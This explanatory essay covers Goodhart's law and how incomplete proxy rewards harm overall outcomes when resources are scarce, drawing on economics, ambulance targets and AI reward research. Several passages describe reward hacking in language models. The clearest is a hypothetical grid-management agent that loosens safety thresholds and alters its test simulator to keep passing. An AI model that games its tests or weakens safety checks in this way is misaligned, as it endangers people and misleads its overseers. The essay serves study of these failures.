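# Proxy rewards under scarcity: how agents that optimise their own score can harm the overall outcome

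## What are Goodhart's law, scarcity and self-prioritising behaviour?

People who design reward systems can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward something they can measure. For example, a school system uses test scores as a measure of education, and a government uses gross domestic product as a measure of welfare. The quantity that earns the reward is called a proxy reward. An agent is anything that chooses between actions and receives a reward that depends on its choice, such as an employee with a bonus, a firm, a robot or a computer program. The overall outcome is the value of the result for everyone the system is meant to serve, including value that no reward measures.

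A proxy reward and the overall outcome often rise together for a while, which is usually why someone chose the proxy. Problems arise when an agent can raise its reward by taking time, money or equipment away from things the reward doesn't measure, including other agents' work. The general problem is best known as Goodhart's law, although Goodhart's own claim was narrower.

### Goodhart, Strathern and Campbell

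In the early 1970s many central banks began to set targets for the quantity of money. Their real concern was inflation, so each tended to pick the measure of money that had so far moved most steadily with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. Britain changed its methods in 1971, and the British economist Charles Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". By 1975 many of the old relationships had broken down. In a later account, reposted on a blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart accepted that the oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have weakened them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the measures central banks had chosen as targets.

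At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on a limited set of observations and no deeper analysis. The explanation, which came later, is that when the authorities change how they control people, people change how they behave, because they now have a reason to meet the target. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Goodhart thought his remark was somewhat more general, since the authorities have incentives too. After announcing a target, they may change their own conduct, or overlook manipulation by those they regulate, to claim success.

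Most people now quote a different sentence: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote it in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper that Cambridge University Press put online in 2009. The paper is about the audit of British universities, whose teaching, research and administration had come under growing national scrutiny.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell (1976) described a similar problem in the evaluation of public programmes in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*. His claim, now known as Campbell's law, was that the more a quantitative indicator is used to make social decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, the year before Goodhart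 spoke in Sydney. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, accept that Campbell's law arguably came first.

The three statements make different predictions, though people often treat them as interchangeable. Goodhart predicted only that a statistical relationship in the economy would fail. A central bank could lose its guide to inflation without inflation getting any worse. Strathern applied the idea to the assessment of institutions, whose staff know what the assessor counts, but her statement is still about a measure losing its value as a measure. Campbell also predicted damage to the activity being measured. He gave the example of school testing, where scores become a worse guide to what pupils know once they become the goal of teaching, and the teaching suffers too. In broad modern usage, Goodhart's law means that a measure tends to stop tracking what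 people chose it to measure once they use it as a target. This definition leaves open whether the overall outcome also gets worse, and of the three, only Campbell predicted that it would.

### How a proxy comes apart from its goal

Proxies can be wrong in more than one way. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth concentrates on incomplete proxies, where the value of a situation depends on *n* features but the reward depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. The remaining features, which matter to the overall outcome but do not affect the agent's reward, are unrewarded attributes. For example, if a courier company pays by the parcel, the condition of the parcels on arrival is an unrewarded attribute. A proxy can also include every relevant feature but weigh them badly, perhaps by counting them equally because nobody knows how much each matters. Or it can measure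 something that has no value in itself but has happened to move with the goal, as when a shop counts visitors because visits and sales used to rise together.

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as the collapse of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy under optimisation. They distinguish four variants by cause.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. The measure equals the goal plus a random error, so anyone who selects for a high measure also selects for a lucky error. For example, an employer who hires the top scorer on an aptitude test hires partly for luck on the day. If ability and luck are independent, normally distributed and have equal variance, a candidate who scores 10 points above the average is, in expectation, only 5 points above it in ability. This effect occurs with every inexact measure. It is fairly harmless by itself, because the high scorer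 still has higher expected ability than an applicant picked at random.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes a measure outside the range where its old relationship to the goal held. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so anyone relying on its highest readings would underestimate the damage.

In causal Goodhart, a person who relies on a measure changes the system by acting on that measure. For example, a developer who uses a map of wind speeds to site windmills, and builds many in one area, slows the wind there below the speeds on the map. This can happen even if the developer understood the original relationship correctly.

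Adversarial Goodhart, the variant closest to Campbell's law, involves another agent with its own aims. According to a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, the British authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

The variants often occur together, and they do not correspond exactly to what Goodhart or Campbell had in mind, since neither gave a formal definition. A statistical relationship can also break down without making the outcome worse. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. The pupils' scores on two tests may then be less closely correlated than before, but this does not mean that anyone is worse off. A failing measure causes harm only when combined with another factor, such as a shortage of resources.

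### When a limit binds

A resource is scarce when its limit binds, so that more for one use or user means less for another. Every resource is finite, but a limit has no effect if nobody reaches it.

Suppose four delivery robots share a depot, and each is rewarded only for its own deliveries. If the depot has four chargers, a robot that stays plugged in until its battery is full harms nobody. If the last few minutes of charging allow it one extra delivery that day, the fleet gains a delivery too.

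If two of the chargers are removed, the robot still gains the same delivery by staying plugged in for the same few minutes, but another robot with an empty battery has to wait and makes three fewer deliveries. This imbalance is plausible because a nearly full battery gains little from a few more minutes, whereas a robot with an empty one cannot work at all.

| Chargers | Robot that stays plugged in | Waiting robot | Whole fleet |
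|---|---|---|---|
| Four | +1 delivery | no robot waits | +1 delivery |
| Two | +1 delivery | −3 deliveries | −2 deliveries |

The robot behaves the same way and earns the same reward in both rows. Economists call the three lost deliveries an externality, a cost or benefit of an action that falls on others and is not counted in the actor's reward. The chargers are a common-pool resource, meaning that many users can draw on them and each one's use leaves less for the rest.

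Whether chargers are scarce depends on how many robots need one at the same time, as well as on the number of chargers. Two would be plenty if the robots returned at different hours, because no robot would ever wait. Even when chargers are scarce, a long charge isn't always harmful. If the last few minutes let the plugged-in robot make three more deliveries and the waiting robot make one fewer, the fleet would do best to leave the first robot plugged in. An agent harms the overall outcome when there isn't enough of a resource to go around and others lose more than the agent gains.

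Every delivery in the depot is real and is exactly what the operator wants, unlike the bred cobras. The reward is incomplete only because it counts one robot's deliveries and leaves out the rest. Neth suggests a comparison that covers both this case and the damaged parcels. Each feature of the world is treated as a party to a negotiation over a fixed stock of resources, and an incomplete reward corresponds to the division that suits only the parties present. A theorem on incomplete rewards states exactly how much the absent parties can lose. An absent party may be an unmeasured quality of one agent's work or another agent in the queue.

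### What an agent may put first

Self-prioritising behaviour raises an agent's own score, share or chance of continuing, but harms the overall outcome by more than the agent gains. The robot that gains one delivery by making another robot lose three is an example. If there were four chargers, the same action would not count as self-prioritising because it would not cause this greater harm.

An agent's score, share and continued operation often go together, but they are separate things. Its score is its proxy reward, here the number of deliveries it makes. Its share is the amount of a resource that it holds or uses. A robot that occupies a charger through a quiet night with a full battery has a large share of the charging time but makes no extra deliveries. Continued operation means that the agent keeps running, without a shutdown or a flat battery. A robot can give up score to keep running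 by skipping a long uphill delivery, or stop running to gain score by draining its battery on one last delivery.

In practice, one of these is often a means to another. A robot must be charged and in service to make deliveries, so someone who sees it sitting at a charger cannot tell what the behaviour favours. A day without orders would help separate the possibilities. If the robot still holds the charger, it cannot be doing so to raise that day's score, though it may be following a habit from busier days.

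The robot can behave this way without a self-concept or a selfish motive. Its controller might consist of a single rule, to unplug at 100 per cent, written by an engineer who did not consider queues. A training process that strengthens whatever tends to precede more deliveries could produce the same habit, even if nothing inside the robot represents itself or the other robots. The word "own" in "its own deliveries" only specifies which parcels the counter includes. People do sometimes act selfishly when they respond to an incentive, but the waiting robot loses three deliveries whether or not a selfish motive caused the delay.

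### Is using a proxy itself the fault?

Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when a simplified metric replaces a complex value. C. Thi Nguyen calls this value capture and argues that the replacement is itself a problem because the metric distorts the values people hold. Neth agrees that something goes wrong but thinks it is not entirely clear what. Every proxy by definition omits part of what matters, but people use proxies because the full value is too complicated to measure, and without one they may have no workable way to decide. Neth concludes that proxies "might be okay if you don't optimize too hard", while also arguing that, under plausible conditions, maximising any fixed proxy eventually makes things worse.

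Part of the disagreement is about what to compare the proxy with, and Neth defines two measures. Let *u* be the true value, *s₀* the starting state and *s\** the state that maximises the proxy. Ideal proxy loss is the highest achievable *u* minus *u*(*s\**), and actual proxy loss is *u*(*s₀*) − *u*(*s\**). Suppose a fleet makes 20 deliveries a day without rewards, 23 when each robot maximises its own count, and 26 under perfect coordination. The ideal loss is 3 and the actual loss is −3, so the reward produces a worse result than perfect coordination but a better one than no reward. Switching to a reward for the overall outcome would be worthwhile only if measuring that outcome took resources worth no more than three deliveries a day. If the per-robot reward had instead reduced the fleet to 17 deliveries, the actual loss would be 3, and the operator would do better to return to the starting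 state.

These calculations take the true values as given. If a metric gradually changes what its users care about, as Nguyen fears, the damage will not appear in either figure. This is a serious worry about depot managers, who may come to care about the delivery count for its own sake, but much less so about robots that had no richer values to lose. The charger example counts against blaming the proxy itself for the harm that one agent's score does to others, because the same reward was harmless with four chargers and lost the fleet two deliveries with two. Neth's phrase about optimising too hard does not quite fit the example either, since the robot optimised no harder with two chargers than with four.

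## Why does a resource limit make an incomplete reward harmful?

In the depot, the harm fell on the robot that had to wait for a charger. A single agent can similarly harm the unrewarded parts of its own work. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent with limited resources whose reward covers only some of what its designer wants, and proves conditions under which the agent leaves the designer worse off than at the start.

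### The model

The state of the world, *s*, is a list of *L* numbers, one for each attribute that matters to the designer. A utility function *U* converts the list into a single number, the overall outcome, which increases with every attribute. The agent's proxy reward is incomplete in Neth's sense because it depends on only *J* of the *L* attributes. It increases with each attribute it includes.

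A second function, *C*, represents the resource limit. It works like resources used minus resources available, so a state is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0. Because *C* also rises with every attribute, each improvement uses some of the available resources, and once *C* reaches zero, the agent cannot raise one attribute without lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value.

The agent starts from a given state and changes the world gradually. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume only that it stays within the possible states and that, given enough time, it brings its reward arbitrarily close to the highest possible level, or increases it without limit if there is no highest level. The agent damages the unrewarded attributes because they take up resources and add nothing to its score, even though nothing in the reward favours the damage itself.

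### Where the unrewarded attributes end up

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the agent settles in a final state, every unrewarded attribute is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose one were still above its floor. The agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a rewarded attribute. This would increase its reward, so the state could not have been final.

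This is not necessarily bad. If a courier company's reward leaves out only the cleanliness of its vans, dirty vans may be an acceptable trade-off for more deliveries.

The second theorem identifies when the harm becomes too great, using a condition called compactness. For any level of utility *u*, the set of states that are both possible and worth at least *u* must be compact. In this setting, that means the set includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. Changing the world far enough in any direction must therefore lead to a state that is either impossible or worth less than *u*.

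In a simple world without this property, there are two attributes, utility is *s₁* + *s₂*, and the budget requires *s₁* + *s₂* ≤ 0. An agent rewarded for *s₁* alone can add a million to *s₁* by taking a million from *s₂*, which leaves the total at zero. It could keep making this trade forever, so the condition fails. The reward is incomplete and the limit binds, but the designer loses nothing as long as the agent wastes nothing, because every trade is one for one. For harm to occur, the trades must get worse as the agent makes more of them.

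If compactness holds for every *u*, then for any level of utility, however low, and any incomplete reward of the kind described, there is a floor for an unrewarded attribute so low that full optimisation ends below that level. Compactness guarantees that, among the possible states with utility of at least *u*, one has the highest reward. From that state, if the floor allows it, the agent can still lower an unrewarded attribute a little and raise a rewarded one. The highest rewards therefore lie outside this group of states, and an agent that gets close enough to them must leave the group. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if compactness fails for some *u*, an agent can fully optimise some incomplete reward while utility keeps returning to at least *u*.

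In the theorem, we first choose a loss and then find a floor low enough to produce it. But if the floors are already fixed, the loss may be small.

### A recommender system

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that chooses what to show users of a website. Its designer cares about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and *U* is the sum of these four attributes. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to, and the designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality.

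The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from the paper. Revenue and engagement start at 1 each, while diversity and well-being start at 7 each. The squares of these values add up to 100, so the limit binds from the beginning. The agent raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers diversity and well-being equally.

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | Overall outcome *U* |
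|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete reward raises *U* until the second row, where it reaches 20, the highest value the limit allows. After that, the reward keeps rising while *U* falls. Most of the damage relative to the start comes at the end, where the agent gives up 2 points of diversity and well-being for an extra 0.14 points of reward. In Neth's terms, the ideal loss is 5.9 and the actual loss is 1.9.

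The turning point depends on each attribute's sensitivity, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's term for how much *U* rises per unit of budget spent on that attribute. Sensitivity is ∂*U*/∂*sᵢ* divided by ∂*C*/∂*sᵢ*, which here equals 1/(2*sᵢ*). At the start, a unit of budget adds 0.5 to *U* if spent on revenue and only 0.07 if spent on well-being. When every attribute stands at 5, the sensitivities are all 0.1. Beyond that point, the agent moves resources from where they raise *U* more to where they raise it less.

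The loss stops at 14.1 because reducing an attribute to zero already frees all the resources it uses. Lower floors would not change this, because the square of −1 is the same as the square of 1, so pushing well-being below zero would use up attention instead of freeing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell write that their example meets the conditions of the second theorem, but this is not quite right. The theorem needs a *C* that rises with every attribute everywhere, and a sum of squares falls as a negative attribute rises towards zero. They are right that every choice of two rewarded attributes can end in a loss, and from the starting state above, any pair leads to 14.1.

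### A loss without a limit

A second invented example does meet the conditions. Let *U* = *s₁* + *s₂*, with a budget that requires exp(*s₁*) + exp(*s₂*) ≤ 2. We can think of *s₁* and *s₂* as the values of two fields that share two units of water, where each field's value is the natural logarithm of the water it receives. An even split gives each field one unit and a value of zero, and no other split has a higher total. Suppose the agent's reward counts only the first field.

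| Water for the first field | Water for the second field | Value of the first (proxy reward) | Value of the second | Overall outcome *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.41 | −0.69 | −0.29 |
| 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.64 | −2.30 | −1.66 |
| 1.999 | 0.001 | 0.69 | −6.91 | −6.22 |

The first field can gain at most 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, because there are only two units of water. The second field's value falls to its floor, however low that is. If the floor is −100, the total ends near −99.3.

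The recommender example has the same form, with 100 units of attention shared among four attributes, each worth the square root of what it receives. In both examples, an extra unit does less good the more an attribute already has, and the agent takes everything from the attributes it has no reward for. An attribute that gets no attention is worth zero, but the logarithmic value of water falls without limit as the water runs out. An incomplete reward is therefore most dangerous when it leaves out something people cannot do without, even if they rarely think about it because there has always been enough.

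### What the result depends on

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption of complete optimisation. An agent that stopped anywhere before the third row of the recommender table would leave the designer better off than at the start. The theorems describe where the agent finishes but don't estimate how long the benefit lasts.

The agent is likely to leave *U* lower than it started only if the resources were already being put to good use. Suppose the recommender had begun with every attribute at 1, which uses only 4 of the 100 units. The agent could then raise revenue and engagement to 7 each before reaching the limit, without reducing diversity or well-being, and *U* would rise from 4 to 16. Reducing diversity and well-being to 0 to raise the other two further would lower *U* to 14.1, which is still far above 4.

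A resource limit may also have no effect if the reward stops rising before the agent reaches the limit. The model excludes this case, but it could arise if a company paid a courier for at most 30 parcels a day. A courier with time to deliver 40 would have no reason to throw the last few over a fence to save time.

Not all attributes compete. A courier who delivers hot food cannot save time by letting it cool, because delivering it quickly also keeps it warm. Economists draw a similar distinction in the theory of multi-task incentives. The model excludes cases like the courier's by assuming that the agent can always lower one attribute and use the freed resources to raise another.

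Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, ran an experiment in which most of these assumptions held. They trained Qwen3-8B, a language model, on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward counted citations, legal jargon and length, but not whether the answer was correct. The model could write at most 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the instructions asked it to end with a line giving its answer. The reward for length kept growing up to about 308 words, which is more than 256 tokens can hold, so the model would run out of tokens before it could earn the full length reward.

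Average response length rose from 136 tokens early in training to the limit. On 320 test questions, the share of responses with a proper answer line fell from 90.0 to 10.9 per cent, and accuracy fell from 50.0 to 7.2 per cent. Under the limit, an answer took up space that could otherwise earn more reward, and responses that ran too long lost their last line. If space had been unlimited, including an answer would not have reduced a long response's reward.

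This is close to the mechanism in the first theorem, with tokens as the scarce resource and the answer line as the unrewarded attribute. However, the experiment used only one model and a deliberately crude reward, and accuracy was already no better than chance at the start. Sahoo and Shenk also cannot yet separate the effect of the limit from a learned tendency to avoid answering. Running the trained model with a higher token limit would help distinguish the two, but they leave this for later work.

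### Overoptimisation in language models

Researchers have measured a rise and fall like the recommender's in a more realistic setting, the training of language models. Developers often train these models using a reward model, which predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Its score is a proxy for what people want. When training against this score goes so far that the responses get worse, researchers call this overoptimisation.

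Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, reported early systematic measurements of overoptimisation made at OpenAI. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses. They then optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, a language model writes *n* responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the proxy score went up.

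Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original model's. The gold score was about *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n* and *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning, where α and β depend on the proxy. The first formula peaks at *d* = α/2β, and the whole gain is lost at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined more slowly. Developers often limit overoptimisation by penalising movement away from the original model. This penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although that may depend on the training settings.

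Gao and colleagues noted that their curves looked very similar to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart effects, and compared this with a proxy that leaves out relevant features. But their experiment did not vary any resource limit, and a reward model can also score responses wrongly because they differ from its training data. We therefore can't conclude from the curve's shape alone that scarcity caused the fall.

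*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods. But an imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that scores every response too high by the same amount. Picking the top response does no harm in this case because the proxy still ranks the responses correctly. The same paper describes work by Khalaf and colleagues in which the true reward could also fall from the start, as it does with the two fields, or fall and then recover.

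Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much further optimisation can usefully go when the proxy learns from more data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion and learned from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-*n* reached. This peak grew extremely slowly, roughly in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The 500-fold increase from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies that square root by only 1.4.

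A plain logarithm fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, so we can be more confident that the growth is slow than about its exact form. Aouad and colleagues also derived the relationship from a mathematical model, in which the useful distance from the original model grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Going beyond that distance risks overoptimisation. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model's preferences in place of people's, and they did not retrain the language model.

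### Two remedies and what they require

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to their model can protect the designer. In both proofs, they assume that *U* has diminishing returns and that each further equal increase in the attributes uses at least as much of the budget as the last (formally, *U* is concave, *C* is convex, and both are smooth).

One remedy is to make the agent hold every unrewarded attribute at its starting value. If the reward also weights the other attributes as *U* does, any gain in reward improves the overall outcome by the same amount. In the recommender example, starting from 1, 1, 7 and 7, this prevents harm but also prevents any improvement. Diversity and well-being use 98 of the 100 units, and revenue and engagement already make the best use of the other 2, so *U* stays at 16 when it could have reached 20. The remedy works better when some of the resource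 is unused at the start. If every attribute started at 1, *U* would rise to 16 and stay there instead of then falling to 14.1.

The designer does not have to reward the protected attributes, but the agent must know what they are and be able to leave them alone. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider this hard because the list of attributes is probably long and partly unknown.

The other remedy is to update the reward. At regular intervals the designer checks the state of the world and either issues a new reward or switches the agent off. This is not enough by itself, because an agent might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny increase in revenue before the designer could react. The best policy against the worst possible agent is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers an unrewarded attribute only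 as much as it must to raise its reward.

With an efficient agent, the designer should reward the *J* attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities. Near the current state, any increase in that reward also increases *U*. The designer has to choose the attributes again before the agent moves too far from that state. In the recommender example, the designer should reward revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, and then switch the agent off.

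That example happens to end at the best possible state, but the method can stall before reaching it. Suppose three attributes stand at 4 and the fourth at 7.2, so *U* is 19.2. The three lower attributes are equally sensitive, but the reward has room for only two, so the designer has to leave one of them out and the guarantee no longer holds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that combining the two remedies solves this. The designer rewards the most and the least sensitive attributes together, the agent holds all the others fixed, and repeated updates lead to the best possible state.

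For this remedy to work, the designer must observe every attribute, including those outside the reward, and know how much each is worth at the margin. The agent must move slowly enough for the designer to keep up, and it must not interfere with the updates or the off switch. The remedy therefore suits a designer who can recognise what matters but cannot write all of it into one reward. It helps much less when the reward leaves out well-being because nobody knows how to measure it.

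Language-model developers do something similar when they collect new human judgements during training and use them to build a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated from their formula that splitting training over the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, each with a new reward model, would raise the final gold score by β*d* log *k*. Going from one round to two would therefore help as much as going from two to four. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

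### How much a safe reward would have to specify

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent does harm because its reward leaves something out and resources are limited. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming a budget or a list of missing attributes. They consider any fixed reward that depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent brought it about, and ask how much information about the designer's preferences it must contain to be safe.

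Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe as performance below a threshold set between the levels reached by two agents. The first agent knows nothing about the world or its designer's wishes, so it is useless but mostly harmless. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and lie there. The second agent is highly capable but maximises an arbitrary reward. It is far more dangerous because it can rearrange the world to suit a goal unrelated to what people want.

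Their main theorem gives a minimum for the information, in bits, that a reward must carry to keep a fully capable agent above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/*p*) × *D*

Here *D* is a KL divergence that grows as the threshold rises further above the level an arbitrary reward would achieve. It roughly reflects how hard it is to identify one safe outcome. Each outcome has some chance that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and the other factor, *p*, is the largest of these chances. If *p* is small, most of the safe outcomes a designer could specify will turn out to be impossible, so the reward has to identify around 1/*p* safe outcomes for at least one to be available.

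The size of this minimum depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose rewards run up to 1, the threshold is 0.5, an arbitrary reward would achieve about 0.01 (including the theorem's allowance for variation), and *p* is one in a billion. Then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 billion bits. A comparison between two responses supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need over two billion comparisons, thousands of times more than in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset. Marklund and colleagues suggest far higher numbers for an imagined agent that maintains a company's software. Their rough guess is that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes.

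In one version of the example, an agent manages the software of an electricity grid. It is rewarded for reducing outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Many outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, and it alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. These changes could cause a major blackout. An agent acting at random would probably not get a single code change accepted. The designer could amend the reward to rule out this failure, but not every failure that nobody has thought of yet.

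The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences are not like this, since anyone who objects to a blackout on Monday will also object to one on Tuesday. Marklund and colleagues partly address the problem by grouping similar outcomes and letting the agent generalise perfectly within each group. They argue that the minimum could still be enormous, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together, and a large group may then be no easier to reach than a single outcome. This argument still assumes that the groups are independent.

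Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, for any limit on how much information a reward can carry, however small, some reward within that limit does better than the best uninformed behaviour when optimised to some limited strength. This fits the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves. But the proof does not provide a way to find the right strength, and holding an agent back also gives up some of the good it could do. Marklund and colleagues suggest that continually updating the reward might get round this, but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe.

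## What happens to unmeasured work when effort is limited?

Employees also have limited time and attention, and economists studied what this means for pay thirty years before Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell modelled the same problem for AI. The usual theory treated a job as a single task, on which people work harder when incentives are stronger. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled a worker with several tasks, only some of which the employer could measure. They wanted to explain why so many employers pay a fixed wage even when they can measure their staff's output well.

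### Why a fixed wage can be best

One example is the American debate over paying teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents feared, like Campbell, that teaching would suffer, because teachers would neglect creative thinking and writing.

In the model, a worker divides attention between a measured task and an unmeasured one. Pay is a fixed sum plus a commission on the measured result. The strain on the worker depends only on the total amount of attention, so an hour on either task is equally tiring. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people are content to work up to some limit and need extra pay only beyond it.

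A worker on a fixed wage therefore works up to that limit and doesn't mind how the time is divided between the tasks, so the employer can ask for the best division. Any commission, however small, pays only for time spent on the measured task, so the worker puts in more hours in total but spends none of them on the unmeasured task.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home renovation. Late completion is common and can be very disruptive, but homeowners rarely offer their builder a bonus for finishing on time, as commercial clients often do. Suppose the job is worthless to the homeowner if the builder ignores detail and courtesy, which can't be measured in a contract. The homeowner then does best to pay a fixed price, even if the builder is indifferent to risk. Commercial clients can use deadlines because their buildings are more standardised and they can check the quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom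 acknowledge that homeowners may instead avoid these bonuses because they often change the design halfway through, which would cancel a deadline clause.

The worker abandons the unmeasured task completely only because the two tasks are perfect substitutes in this version. In a more general version, attention shifts gradually. If the measure is exact, or the worker is indifferent to risk, and both tasks get some attention, the best commission rate is

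α = *B₁* − *B₂* × (*C₁₂*/*C₂₂*)

Here *B₁* and *B₂* are the values to the employer of a little more attention to the measured and the unmeasured task. The fraction is the amount of attention the unmeasured task loses when the measured one gains a unit. If both values are 1 and the loss is 0.6, the best commission is 0.4, or 40 per cent of the value of extra measured work. If *B₂* is 2 instead, the formula gives −0.2, which means the employer would like to charge the worker for good measured results. But workers can usually make a measured result worse without any loss to themselves, so in practice the commission should be zero.

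The fraction can also be negative when two tasks help each other, as when the courier keeps food hot by delivering it quickly. The employer should then pay a higher commission than the measured task alone would justify. The formula therefore supports weak incentives only where the measured and unmeasured parts of a job compete for the same attention.

The case for a fixed wage also depends on the worker doing some unmeasured work without extra pay, because otherwise the employer would get no work in return for the wage. Employers can sometimes avoid the problem by dividing the jobs differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it is best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and to tie only the first worker's pay strongly to results.

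The evidence cited for the model is suggestive but indirect. American electronics firms tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent agents where they found individual sales hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees paid at most 10 per cent of their sales in royalties, while managers of company-owned outlets typically received no explicit incentive. The model explains this difference because franchisees own the outlet's long-term value and lose money if they neglect it. Prendergast's (1999) survey of research on incentives reported more direct evidence that workers shift towards the activities their contracts reward.

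*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) showed that incentives generally fall short of the best possible whenever pay depends on something other than the employer's own objective, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. This can happen even when the measure covers every task, because it may reward an action at the wrong times. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives an example from later work by Baker and colleagues, in which a garage pays its mechanics for each completed repair. The mechanic and the customer both gain when a faulty car is repaired, but the mechanic also gains by persuading the customer to repair a car that has nothing wrong with it.

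### England's eight-minute ambulance target

England's ambulance services are a good test because several kinds of call competed for the same vehicles, and the government attached different consequences to each. They sorted emergency calls into category A, which might be immediately life-threatening, and the less urgent categories B and C. By March 2001, they were supposed to reach 75 per cent of category A calls within eight minutes.

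Few did so until the government added ambulance services to its star ratings in 2002. Each service received zero to three stars every year. Ministers publicly named services with no stars as failing, and the chief executives of those services risked losing their jobs. A service that reached fewer than 65 per cent of category A calls in eight minutes would get no stars. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, compared the results for different standards. There were 32 services in the first year and 31 afterwards.

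| Standard | Role in the star ratings | Services meeting it, 2000–01 | 2002–03 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 17 | 26 |
| 95% of category B and C calls within 14 minutes (urban) or 19 (rural) | Lesser target, dropped in April 2004 | 13 | 13 | 7 |
| 75% of category B and C calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last figure in the middle row covers only April to September 2004, the six months after that target was dropped from the ratings. Services improved greatly on the standard that they could lose their stars for missing, and hardly at all on the one that the ratings left out. The multi-task model predicts this pattern, although the figures don't show how many ambulances the services diverted from less urgent calls. Some staff alleged that services had moved vehicles into towns, where they could reach more calls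 within eight minutes, and left rural patients waiting longer.

Part of the reported improvement was false. The health inspectorate plotted response times and found that some services had suspiciously many calls at or just under eight minutes and too few just over. About a third of services had "corrected" their times by hand. The share of calls classed as category A also varied fivefold between services, which suggests that they disagreed about what counted as life-threatening. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues reclassified calls to meet the target, but the inspectorate found hard evidence of this only once.

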